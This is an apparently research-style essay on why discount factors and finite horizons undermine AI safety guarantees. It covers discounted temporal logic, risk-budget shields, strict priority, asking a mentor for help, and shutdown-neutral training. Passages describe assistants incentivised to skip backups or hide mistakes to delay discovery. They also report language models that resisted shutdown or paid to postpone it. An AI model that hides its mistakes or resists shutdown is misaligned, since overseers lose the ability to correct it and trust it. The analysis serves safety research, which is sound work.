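An assistant that maximises a discounted sum will accept a late harm whenever it comes with a large enough early gain. A harm n rounds away outweighs a present gain only if it is more than γ^(−n) times as large.

| Rounds until the harm | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 times | 1.1 times | 1.01 times |
| 100 | 38,000 times | 2.7 times | 1.1 times |
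| 1,000 | about 10^46 times | 23,000 times | 2.7 times |

Suppose an assistant with γ = 0.99 can gain 1 unit of reward now by skipping a backup, but will lose 20,000 units in round 1,000 because the backup is missing. It skips the backup. In round 999, it would give up as much as 19,800 units to have the backup. Its preferences haven't changed, but the loss is now only one round away, and the assistant made the decision 999 rounds earlier.

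If utilities have a fixed range, a distant harm may never be large enough to outweigh a present gain. With utilities between −1 and 1, a single bad round lowers utility by at most 2 before discounting. At γ = 0.99, a loss of that size cannot deter a present gain of even 0.01 if it is 528 or more rounds away. A lasting harm deters better because it counts in every round once it begins. With the same γ, a permanent loss that starts in 1,000 rounds needs to be only 232 times as large per round as the present gain to outweigh it.

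A fixed horizon gives an assistant no reason to avoid harm that comes after it, however large the harm. An assistant with T = 100, which counts rounds 0 to 99, will take a gain of 0.01 in round 99 even if this causes a catastrophe in round 100. The same problem arises when people score an assistant's work on delivery. Code that passes its tests but starts corrupting data a month later still gets a full score.

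A horizon that moves forward with the assistant does not fix this. Suppose the assistant always looks 100 rounds ahead and takes an action that causes harm 150 rounds later. The harm has no weight when the assistant acts, and by the time it enters the horizon about 50 rounds later, it may be too late to prevent.

Discounting and finite horizons also reward postponing a harm. Suppose an assistant with a 100-round horizon and no discounting faces a loss of 50 in round 95. It will give up as much reward to delay the loss until after the last round as to prevent it. At γ = 0.99, postponing a loss by 69 rounds halves its weight. If the loss comes from someone discovering a mistake, the assistant raises its return by hiding the mistake for a while.

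### Temporal logic with a discount

Researchers in formal verification, who prove mathematically that a system meets its specification, have studied this tendency in detail. They often write specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements about whole runs, such as "p always holds" or "p eventually holds". A run either satisfies such a statement or violates it, and a late violation counts as much as an early one.

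In *Discounting in LTL*, Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014) extended linear temporal logic so that a run can satisfy a statement to a degree between 0 and 1. They wanted to measure quality. If a specification requires a system to answer every request eventually, a system that answers sooner should score higher. Their logic keeps the ordinary operators alongside the discounted ones, so an engineer can discount waiting times and still require a plain "always" for safety.

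*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) instead discounts every operator by a factor λ below 1. "Always p" then scores 1 − λ^n, where n is the first round in which p fails, or 1 if p never fails. This helps when nobody can prevent the failure, because ordinary logic then gives every policy a score of 0, while the discounted score is highest for the policy that fails last. A later failure may leave people time to repair the system.

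Under discounting, a policy that fails late scores almost as well as one that never fails. With λ = 0.99, a policy that is certain to fail in round 1,000 scores 0.99996. That is higher than the average score of 0.9999 for a policy with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing immediately and no risk afterwards.

Under discounting, the best policy can even be to obey a prohibition for a while and then break it. Suppose an assistant must eventually finish a task and must never act without approval, but the person will never approve the last step. In ordinary logic, no policy satisfies both requirements. In the discounted version, the combined score is the lower of the two requirements' scores. If the assistant takes the last step without approval in round n, it scores λ^n for finishing and 1 − λ^n for obeying the rule until then. The lower score is greatest when both are about 0.5, so with λ = 0.99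 the best policy is to wait 69 rounds and then act without approval. This is an instance of a general pattern that Alur and colleagues describe for a goal that competes with an "always" requirement.

They also prove that any specification with a single discount factor can be turned into a discounted sum of rewards, using a reward machine, which is a reward function with a finite memory. For "always p", the machine pays 1 − λ per round until p first fails and nothing afterwards. The discounted total is

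(1 − λ)(1 + λ + … + λ^(n−1)) = 1 − λ^n.

Averaged over all possible runs, this is 1 minus the discounted failure probability. Discounted logic and the discounted constraint therefore give almost no weight to violations in the same late rounds.

Replacing the discount with a fixed horizon loses other distinctions. Alur and colleagues point out that "p happens again and again forever" and "p eventually holds for good" then both mean that p holds in the last round. A single review in the last round would therefore satisfy a requirement that people keep reviewing an assistant.

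### Why better rewards do not solve the problem

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that a designer who knows the possible states and actions, but not the probabilities of each action's results, cannot in general choose rewards and γ so that the discounted sum agrees with the safety property. The two agree only if, whatever the probabilities are, every policy with the highest discounted sum also has the highest chance of satisfying the property.

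Their written proof concerns the requirement of eventually reaching a goal, and they note that a small change covers safety. The safety version can go as follows:

1. An assistant chooses between two routes. Suppose that route A leads to an immediate violation and route B never leads to one. The rewards must then favour B by some margin.
2. Now change the probabilities slightly. Give A a tiny chance of staying safe forever, and give B a tiny risk of a violation in every round. B is now certain to fail eventually, so A has the better chance of meeting the requirement.
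3. Because of discounting, rewards after some round t add up to only a small part of the margin. If B's risk is low enough, a violation before round t is very unlikely. The discounted values of both routes have then barely moved, and the rewards still favour B.

The result holds even for rewards that depend on everything that has happened so far.

It also shows how demanding the standard is. Route A is almost certain to fail immediately, while route B might last for a billion rounds, and most people would choose B. The theorem counts against discounting only if what people care about is the probability of ever failing in an endless run. A critic of discounting has a stronger case with less extreme figures, such as a 1% risk now against a risk of 1 in 10,000 in every round of a deployment lasting 10,000 rounds.

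### Average reward and its price

The long-run average reward does agree with the safety property. Suppose a reward machine gives 1 per round until the first violation and 0 forever after. The average is 1 if no violation ever happens and 0 if one happens in any round, however late, so the assistant that disobeys from round 986 onwards would score 0 instead of 99.99% of the maximum. The expected average therefore equals the probability that no violation ever happens. Alur and colleagues (2021) use this construction to show that average reward can express both safety and eventually reaching a goal, whatever the probabilities.

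Some requirements, such as "people review the assistant again and again, forever", are harder to express as average reward. If the machine receives only whether a review is taking place, a run with ever rarer reviews can get a low average even though it meets the requirement. The 2021 paper proves that no machine of this kind works in every environment. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem with a machine that also records which transitions between states have occurred. This machine can translate every LTL requirement into average reward, but it may need a memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

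Average reward suits safety better than it suits tasks. An assistant that does nothing for a million rounds and then works perfectly has the same average reward as one that works perfectly from the start. A larger weakness of average reward is that a tiny error in the model of the world can change it completely, as in Lobel and Parr's example.

Alur and colleagues' 2023 paper illustrates this with a choice between two actions. One is perfectly safe, and the other carries a small risk of leading to a permanently unsafe state each time the learner takes it. The learner doesn't know which is which. If the risk is one in a million, there is a 99% chance that 10,000 trials of the risky action will cause no failure. But if the learner mistakenly chooses that action and repeats it forever, it will eventually fail.

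The risk could also be smaller than one in a million, so no number of trials chosen in advance is enough. The 2021 paper proves this. Suppose we want an algorithm that, with high probability, proposes a bad policy at most N times, where N does not depend on the unknown risk. If the risk is low enough, the first 2N + 1 trials will probably look the same whichever action is the risky one. A policy that is good in one case is bad in the other, so any algorithm will fail to meet this requirement in at least one of them. In the theorem, the learner can start again after every failure, but an assistant that has deleted someone's files cannot.

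Discounting makes the problem learnable. At γ = 0.99, repeating the one-in-a-million action forever gives a discounted failure probability of only 0.0001, so a learner that has to come within 0.001 of the best score no longer needs to tell the two actions apart. The guarantee holds because discounting makes choosing the wrong action a negligible mistake, which is also what the critics object to.

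### How close to 1 is close enough

One compromise is to keep the discounted sum but choose γ close enough to 1 that the best policy is also best for the long-run average. Such a γ always exists in a finite model with known probabilities. A policy is called Blackwell optimal if it stays optimal for every γ from some value up to 1. Each fixed policy's return is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the return curves of two policies cross only finitely many times unless the curves are identical. A finite model has finitely many deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, so their ranking stops changing once γ is above the last crossing.

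The Blackwell threshold is the lowest γ above which every discount-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, show that a developer can find a Blackwell-optimal policy using any γ known to lie above the threshold, without knowing the threshold itself.

The threshold depends on the smallest risks in the model. The assistant from the earlier example, with a 1% risk in the first round only, has a lower lifetime failure probability than one with any constant risk h above zero per round. But the discounted sum favours it only if γ is high enough.

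| Constant risk per round | γ must exceed | Effective horizon at that γ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9901 | 101 |
| 1 in a million | 0.999901 | 10,101 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.99999901 | 1,010,101 |

If the constant risk is exactly zero, the ranking reverses, and the assistant without any risk is better at every γ. The threshold therefore climbs towards 1 as the risk shrinks, then drops to 0 when the risk disappears. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, note that such jumps make the threshold hard to use with a model learned from noisy data. Their algorithm's recommendations are correct with a probability approaching 1, but it can certify one in finite time only if exactly one policy satisfies the Bellman optimality conditions, which compare policies first by long-run average and then by early gains. Their analysis also assumes that every state can be reached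 from every other, so it leaves out permanent violations.

Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, calculate values of γ that are certain to be high enough. Their calculation requires whole-number rewards, a finite number of states and probabilities that are fractions with a known common denominator. If the denominator is 10,000, any nonzero risk must be at least 1 in 10,000, and in the example above any γ over 0.9901 is enough. Nobody knows the denominator for an assistant that deals with people. A developer could estimate the probabilities from test data, but 10,000 trials are too few to measure a risk of one in a million reliably, so the resulting γ would be safe only for the estimated model.

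A known model can also require an impractically high γ. Allamigeon and colleagues cite examples with n states in which the effective horizon at the threshold is on the order of 2^(n/3), or about a thousand for 30 states and a billion for 90. For some learning methods, the data needed grows with the cube of the effective horizon, so going from 100 rounds to 10,000 multiplies the data by a million. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* also warns that when γ is very close to 1, rounding may prevent a computer from distinguishing between policies that have the same long-run average but differ in their early rewards.

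Le and colleagues' algorithm solves a series of discounted problems instead of relying on a single γ. It sets γ = 1 − 1/k for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, solving each problem more accurately than the last. They prove that from some k onwards, every policy it finds is optimal for the long-run average. However, the algorithm doesn't show when it has reached that k, and the impossibility theorem rules out a general limit on how long this takes.

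### When deployment really does end

Defenders of discounting can reply that no deployment runs forever. If γ is the real probability that a deployment continues after each round, the discounted failure probability is the actual chance of a violation before the deployment ends. For the assistant with a constant risk of 1 in 10,000, that chance is 0.99%. The assistant would almost certainly fail if it ran for 100,000 rounds, but with a 1% chance of ending after each round, only about one deployment in 20,000 reaches even round 986.

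This is a good answer when γ comes from data about how long deployments last. Developers often choose γ for other reasons, such as stable training, and the error can then be large. If deployments really end with a probability of 0.1% per round, the same assistant has a 9.1% chance of a violation, about nine times the figure calculated with γ = 0.99. Even when late rounds are rare for a single deployment, some of many copies will reach them. Among a million deployments with γ = 0.99, about 50 would reach round 986.

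The reply accounts for the chance that a violation happens, but not for the harm that follows. Leaked medical records stay leaked after the assistant is retired. If an assistant's action causes damage 1,000 rounds later whether or not the assistant is still running, the end of the deployment is no reason to discount that damage.

### Discounting and safe arrival

A discounted value can still answer some yes-or-no questions about safety exactly. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) train a robot to return to a small region where a controller can provably keep it safe indefinitely. The robot earns 1 when it first arrives, and nothing if it enters an unsafe state before then. If the effects of its actions aren't random, a route that arrives safely after N steps has a discounted value of γ^N, and a route that fails has a value of 0. For any γ between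 0 and 1, the best achievable value is therefore above 0 exactly when safe arrival is possible.

Discounting helps here because it favours the fastest safe route. In a simulated quadrotor task, a policy trained on this value recovered from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for a hand-designed policy.

The result is consistent with the impossibility theorems because arrival happens once, at a finite time, and the proven controller handles the infinite time that follows. The assumption that actions have deterministic outcomes also removes the tiny probabilities those theorems depend on.

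In practice, very small values can be hard to distinguish from zero. At γ = 0.9, a safe route of 1,000 steps is worth about 10^(−46), which standard single-precision arithmetic rounds to 0. At γ = 0.99, a safe route of more than 687 steps is worth less than 0.001, so it is indistinguishable from no route at all in a learned estimate with an error of 0.001.

When outcomes are random, a positive value shows only that safe arrival is possible, not that it is likely. Yun and colleagues prove that the discounted value is then the probability of arriving safely before a random ending, so maximising it can favour speed over safety. Suppose one route arrives after a single step with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails, while another always arrives safely but takes 100 steps. At γ = 0.99 the risky route is worth 0.495 and the safe route 0.366, so the best policy takes the risky route.

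## The case for keeping safety out of the discounted sum

The robot in the last example takes the risky route because γ both gives it a reason to hurry and determines how much a safe but slow arrival is worth. A designer can separate these effects by applying γ only to the task and using a separate rule for safety. Researchers have proposed four such rules: a limit on the lifetime failure probability, a strict ranking of safety above the task, a product of each round's chance of avoiding catastrophe, and preferences that don't depend on when shutdown happens.

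### A risk budget enforced by a shield

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent to maximise an ordinary discounted reward under one condition: the undiscounted probability of ever reaching an unsafe state must not exceed p. They enforce the condition with a shield, a program that restricts which moves the agent can make. It works as follows:

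1. For every state, calculate the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state that any policy could achieve from there. For an unsafe state this minimum is 1. The calculation must never come out too low, so the researchers use an algorithm that closes in on the true value from both sides and take the upper figure.
2. Give the agent a risk budget, which starts at p.
3. Before each move, the agent divides its budget among the states that might follow. The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, cannot exceed the present budget. No state can receive less than its minimum from step 1.
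4. Block any choice that allows no such division, and train the agent on the choices that remain.

Suppose the agent has a risk budget of 1%. A move leads with probability 0.9 to a state with a minimum risk of 0.1%, and with probability 0.1 to a state with a minimum risk of 5%. The move needs a budget of 0.9·0.1% + 0.1·5% = 0.59%, so the shield allows it, and the agent can keep the rest for later. If the worse state had a minimum risk of 20%, the move would need 2.09%, and the shield would not let the agent choose it with certainty. The agent could still choose at random between this move and one that needs only 0.1%, as long as it took the riskier move no more than 45% of the time.

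The guarantee follows from the same inequality that would have fixed Nayebi's meter for loss of control. The budget is never negative, it never rises on average, and an unsafe state requires a budget of 1. The probability that the budget ever reaches 1 is therefore at most its starting value, p, and this bound does not involve γ or T.

The budget also serves as a memory, which the policy may need: when the reward is discounted and the risk is not, the best policy may depend on what has happened so far as well as the current state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, if some policy has a risk strictly below p, the best policy inside the shield approaches the best of all policies that meet the limit as the values used for the minimum risks become more exact.

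They tested the method in six small environments, with limits on the failure probability between 0.1% and 5%. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training and afterwards. In four grid games it came close to the maximum reward of 1. Two standard methods that learn the limit by trial and error also appeared to stay within it in the end, but neither earned a good reward in every environment. The shield slowed learning most in a game where the shortest path runs through lava and the agent has to find a bridge.

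This guarantee requires the designer to know the probability of every transition that affects safety. For one version of Pac-Man, that meant modelling the ghost but not the coins, and the model still had more than 100,000 states. Nobody has such a model of how people will react to an assistant's emails. If the model omitted a small constant risk, a violation would be almost certain in a long enough run, whatever the budget.

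*Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action up to a fixed last round T is safe. The guarantee does not cover later rounds. Checking only the next action would not be enough, because it could let a car get within one metre of a wall at 100 km/h, when no safe action is left. The method does not need known transition probabilities, but it assumes that similar situations are similarly safe and that the designer already knows a cautious policy that keeps the situation from changing much in one round, such as driving slowly at a constant speed. An assistant that only writes drafts may have an equivalent policy, but one that is halfway through moving a company's database may not.

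### Strict priority

In a weighted sum, the safety weights must grow with the total weight of the rounds, because a patient assistant can gain more task utility from a violation. A lexicographic ordering removes this problem. The assistant compares options on safety first and considers the task only when they tie, just as words in a dictionary are sorted by their second letter only when their first letters match.

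*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) applies this idea to shutdown. Ordinary numbers have the Archimedean property, meaning that enough copies of any gain, however small, add up to more than any given penalty. The paper uses utilities without this property, so no amount of task utility can outweigh one disobeyed shutdown instruction. This ordering is the same at γ = 0.9, at γ = 0.999 and without discounting.

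They also show that the top priority must depend on what the person has asked for. If being off had a fixed value, the assistant would have a reason either to seek shutdown or to resist it. So the top priority must rank whichever state the person requests, on or off, above the other. The designer must also count interference with the request as a violation. Otherwise the assistant could obey every instruction it received while preventing the person from giving any that conflicted with its other objectives.

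Strict priority works badly when every option carries some risk. Suppose one way of doing a job is worth 1,000 and has a violation risk of 1 in a billion, while another is worth 1 and has a risk of 0.9 in a billion. Under strict priority, the assistant must choose the second. Risk estimates learned from data almost never tie exactly, so tiny errors in them would decide almost every choice, and the value of the task would almost never matter. The designer could treat all risks below some limit as equal, but if the limit applied to each round, the permitted risks would add up across rounds. The limit has to cover the assistant's whole lifetime, which turns strict priority back into a risk budget.

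Stating a priority in words is different from building it into an objective. Benavoli and colleagues suggest that a developer's instructions, given in the system prompt, could take strict priority over a user's. But they note that in Schlatter and colleagues' shutdown experiment, most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

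A designer who ranks safety first may still discount within the safety score, which has strange effects when a violation is unavoidable. Suppose the assistant can only choose when the violation happens, and its safety score is minus the discounted penalty. With a penalty of 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted penalty is 0.366 for a violation in round 100 and 0.362 for one in round 101. Because safety ranks first, the assistant will give up any amount of task utility for this tiny improvement. It faces the same choice in the next round, so it could keep postponing the violation for as long as it runs and never do any work, even if the delay made the eventual harm worse.

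If the safety score is the lifetime failure probability instead, every option scores 100%, so the timing depends only on the task. This removes the preference for delay, but once a first violation is certain, further violations no longer affect the score, and the assistant behaves as though it had no safety rule. Counting all violations without discounting them avoids both problems over a finite number of rounds.

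Discounting can be harmless even within the top priority if the designer scores safety only once. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers a reward of 1 for meeting a requirement. If every run pays the reward in the same final round H, discounting multiplies every policy's score by γ^H and leaves the ranking unchanged. If a run can end early, in round T, the reward is worth γ^T, which favours meeting the requirement sooner, just as discounting a penalty favours postponing a violation. At γ = 0.99, a reward for 1,000 rounds without a violation is worth 0.00004. Almost any task gain would outweigh that in a sum, but the size of the reward does not matter when safety is ranked strictly above the task.

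### Multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) multiplies the payoffs from each round instead of adding them. Each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far. The agent tries to maximise the product, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

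The numbers in this three-round example are extreme, to make the difference easy to see:

| Plan | Chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round | Product | Plain sum | Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady risk | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.216 | 1.8 | 1.63 |
| Certain disaster at the end | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.90 |
| Certain disaster at the start | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.71 |

Only the first plan offers any chance of survival, yet it scores lowest on both sums. The discounted sum also gives a late disaster a higher score than an early one, while the product gives both the same score. Replacing each figure with the chance of having survived so far would reduce the last plan's score to 0, but the plan that ends in disaster would still score 1.90, against 1.10 for the steady one.

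Maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of its factors. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so nothing can make up for a round that is certain to end in catastrophe. The agent can still trade small risks against each other, and will accept a 0.1% risk in one round to avoid a 0.2% risk in another. An agent using a strict ranking based on lifetime failure probability would make the same choice.

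An agent cannot learn these chances by experiment, since it may not be able to try again after one failure. Plaut and colleagues therefore let it ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. The agent should become almost as safe as the mentor while asking for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

They first prove that this is impossible in general. Suppose situations are points on a line divided into 10,000 sections, and one of two actions is correct in each section. A wrong action carries a 0.005% risk of catastrophe in the middle of a section. The risk falls to zero at the edges, so it averages 0.0025%. Over a million rounds, an agent that asks for help 1,000 times can learn the correct action for at most a tenth of the sections. If it guesses in the others, it makes about 450,000 mistakes, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor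 is perfectly safe. Similar examples show that when the number of requests grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, the worst-case gap between the mentor's safety and the agent's approaches 100%.

The positive result needs two further assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known family that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless, and an action that is right in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm, but it asks for help when it is about to take an action that the mentor has not shown in a similar enough situation. It also asks at random from time to time.

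If n numbers describe each situation, then apart from constants and logarithms:

- the gap in safety between mentor and agent shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n+1));
- the number of requests for help grows no faster than T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

For n = 1, T must be 8 times as large to halve the guaranteed gap and 64 times as large to halve the guaranteed share of rounds with a request. For n = 10, these factors are about 2 million and 4 trillion. The guarantees are upper limits, so a real agent may do better, but for anything as complicated as office work the theorem allows the agent to ask almost all the time.

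Safety guarantees don't usually get stronger as the number of rounds grows. This one does because the designer fixes the number of rounds, T, in advance, and a larger T makes the agent more cautious from the start. With n = 1, the distance at which the agent asks for help is 0.01 for a thousand rounds and 0.0001 for a million. The theorem does not cover an agent that is set up for a thousand rounds and then runs for longer.

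The guarantee also depends on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor has even a slight chance of failing in every round, the agent can match the mentor perfectly and still be almost certain to fail over a long deployment. Plaut and colleagues reply that if no nearly perfect mentor exists for an application, it may be better not to build that application.

The product doesn't measure performance on the task. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) add task performance back as an undiscounted sum of rewards, in environments where mistakes can be permanent. They compare the agent's total with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Some earlier guarantees compared the two only from the agent's current state, so an agent could be rated perfect even after an irreversible disaster. Under assumptions like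 those of the 2024 paper, they prove that both the shortfall in reward and the number of requests for help grow more slowly than T. If the mentor earns a steady reward, an early disaster that forfeits all later reward reduces the agent's total by an amount proportional to T. The probability of such a disaster must therefore approach zero as T grows.

### Preferences only between lives of equal length

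*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) deals only with resistance to shutdown, whereas a shield or a mentor can cover many kinds of violation. The paper proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), with the aim of removing the motive to resist. A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

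Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it reliably chooses X, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each. Under POST, the agent lacks a preference between a short life and a long one, and still lacks one if either becomes much better. This violates Completeness, one of the conditions of Thornley's theorem on patience, so the theorem does not apply.

An example adapted from Thornley shows how this works when the agent is unsure when shutdown will come. In the first round, the agent can leave its shutdown button alone and earn 1, or block the button and earn nothing. The chance of shutdown after that round is 90% if it leaves the button alone and 10% if it blocks it. If it is still running in the second round, it earns 2 whichever it chose, and then stops running. Without discounting, leaving the button alone is worth 1 + 0.1·2 = 1.2 and blocking it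 is worth 0.9·2 = 1.8, so an ordinary agent blocks it.

Among lives of equal length, leaving is better than blocking. If shutdown comes after one round, leaving yields 1 and blocking yields 0. If it comes after two, leaving yields 3 and blocking yields 2. The difference would be 1 for any γ. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, leads an agent to choose this way, so that it never gives up reward to shift probability between different lengths. The agent can therefore have a high γ for its task without a stronger motive to stay on. But resisting shutdown must reduce its reward at least slightly, because POST gives it no reason to turn down a way to influence the timing that loses no reward.

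The training method is called DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The name is misleading in a discussion of γ, because its discount applies to repetition and not to time. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, have an agent play the same small game many times in a row. In game number i, the reward for a coin of value c is

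λ^(N − (i−1)/k)·c/m.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is how often the agent has already chosen the current length in this series, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a life of that length. Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent chose the longer length in the first two games. In the third game, collecting everything is worth 0.9 in a long life and 1.11 in a short one.

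The agent cannot tell which game in the series it is playing, so it cannot alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time and collect as much as possible within the length it chooses. The experiment also used an ordinary time discount factor, γ = 0.95, which affects only how the agent ranks lives of the same length.

After training, the researchers measured neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses both lengths equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of available coins the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. Agents trained with DReST scored 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness, while ordinary agents scored 0.20 and 0.94.

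To use the divisor m, the designer must know how much an agent could achieve in each length of life. In a separate test without the divisor, neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as one length offered no more than ten times as much as the other. However, an agent can score 0.5 and still choose one length 89% of the time.

Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks and tested the agents on unfamiliar games. Two groups of these agents scored about 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, while ordinary agents scored 0. Both groups also collected more of the available coins, scoring 0.74 against 0.67 and 0.64 for the ordinary agents. The researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from memorizing the training games.

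The same team trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on written choices between shorter and longer tasks. Training lowered Qwen's probability of choosing the longer task from 99.5% to 49%, and Llama's from 79% to 50%. In a second test, the models could accept lower scores to make a later shutdown more likely, a choice they had not seen in training. In one case, a model drafting a speech has a 60% chance of an early shutdown with a score of 4 and a 40% chance of a late one with a score of 9. It can spend effort to change the chances to 30% and 70%, but each score then drops by 1. Doing so raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5 but makes the speech worse whether shutdown comes early or late.

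| Model | Average probability of paying, before and after training | Cases where paying was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62%, 30% | 59%, 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42%, 23% | 53%, 0% |

When the trained Qwen model could influence shutdown without giving anything up, it was close to indifferent, as the theory predicts. Llama had learned a cruder rule and tended not to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its work however long it ran. These are small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the results are weak evidence about an agent that has to discover for itself that it could delay its shutdown.

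Thorstad objects that indifference to length can sacrifice performance without limit. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short life or 100 in a long one. A neutral agent chooses each half the time and collects 50.5 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 100. If the long life offered 10,000 coins, the neutral agent would collect about 5,000 fewer than the ordinary agent on average. Its usefulness score would still be perfect, because the score is based only on the most it could have collected in a life of the length it chose. Thorstad compares this to reasoning that you should not pay your taxes because you will be better off with the money whether or not you go to jail, which ignores the effect of paying on whether you go to jail.

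Cullen and colleagues accept that their score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. The main reply is that an agent in use rarely knows how long it will run under each option. Thornley argues that it will act as if it could not change the chance of shutdown at each moment, and do its best on that basis. In the earlier example, building the tool was worthwhile for the assistant whenever γ exceeded 0.8. With γ = 0.99 and a fixed 1% chance of shutdown per round, its effective discount factor is 0.98, so it builds the tool. It still gives up nothing to keep itself running, and an impatient agent cannot combine these two behaviours.

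The reply does not cover cases where people would want the agent to keep itself running longer, for example by renewing the lease on its server before a long job. If the end of the lease counts as shutdown, a neutral agent will not pay for the renewal, so people must do it themselves. How much this reduces performance in practice is unknown. Measuring what neutral agents achieve overall, instead of within each length, would show this, but Cullen and colleagues leave that test to future work.

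### What happens as the number of rounds grows

| Design | Guarantee for large T | What can still add up |
|---|---|---|
| Shield with a risk budget | The chance of ever failing stays at or below p | Risks missing from the model |
| Strict priority | The safest option always ranks first, but its risk has no limit | Risks that every option carries |
| Product with a mentor | The gap to the mentor's safety shrinks towards zero, if the designer fixes T in advance | The mentor's own risk and the number of requests |
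| Same-length preferences | The agent never pays to change when shutdown comes | Lapses in what the agent has learned |

Of the four designs, the shield gives the strongest guarantee in a known environment, and asking a mentor for help is the only one that lets the agent learn about an unknown environment. Same-length preferences need no model of the environment, but an agent that never resists shutdown may still leak a customer's data. A designer could combine the designs, for instance by using a shield where the risks are known and a mentor where they are not.

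In all four designs, small errors in each round still accumulate. The trained Qwen model, for example, paid to influence its shutdown with an average probability of 30%. Over ten independent choices at that rate, it would have a 97% chance of paying at least once. If it always gave its most likely answer, the rate would fall to 0.6% per choice, but the chance of paying at least once in 100 independent choices would still be about 45%.

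## Does the training horizon determine what a model cares about?

The theorems about γ and T describe an objective that an agent maximises, but developers don't write such an objective into a language model. They set γ and T in the training algorithm. After each attempt at a task, the algorithm computes the return that followed each move and adjusts the network to make moves with high returns more likely. The finished model turns text into probabilities for the next token, and it contains neither number. It may behave as if it maximised a sum with the same γ and T, or it may be more or less patient than that.

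A mismatch between the training horizon and what the model cares about would affect the four views differently. The safety weights in the repaired off-switch guarantee depend on γ, so a developer who relied on the training value could set them too low for the model. A mismatch would weaken the case for impatience most, since a short training horizon offers no protection if the trained model makes plans for next year. Critics of discounting might welcome a mismatch, because a model trained on ten-minute tasks could still refuse to do something that would cause harm a decade later. A shield that blocks risky moves works whatever the model cares about.

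A behavioural definition of "caring" is enough here. A model cares about a result if it will give up something else to bring it about.

### Undiscounted training on short episodes

According to Yang and colleagues, researchers have rarely trained language models with a discount factor other than the usual γ = 1. A training episode is usually a single response, which ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Often the only reward comes at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

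Within the episode, this objective is as patient as possible, but like any finite horizon it gives no weight to what happens afterwards.

When the only reward comes at the end of an answer, lowering the discount factor γ mostly penalizes length. If an answer takes K tokens and is right with probability p, its expected return is about p·γ^K. At γ = 0.9999, a correct answer is worth 0.905 after 1,000 tokens and 0.819 after 2,000. The extra 1,000 tokens therefore raise the expected return only if they increase the chance of being right by more than about a tenth in relative terms, for example from 80% to 89%. Because each answer is rewarded when it ends, training never discounts a result next year relative to one today.

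### Discounting makes models brief

In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) used this effect to shorten the reasoning that models write before they answer. They prove that, for a finite set of policies and γ close enough to 1, the best policy maximises accuracy first and only then minimises the length of its correct answers. In their experiments, they multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ once for each reasoning token and left the reward for correct formatting undiscounted.

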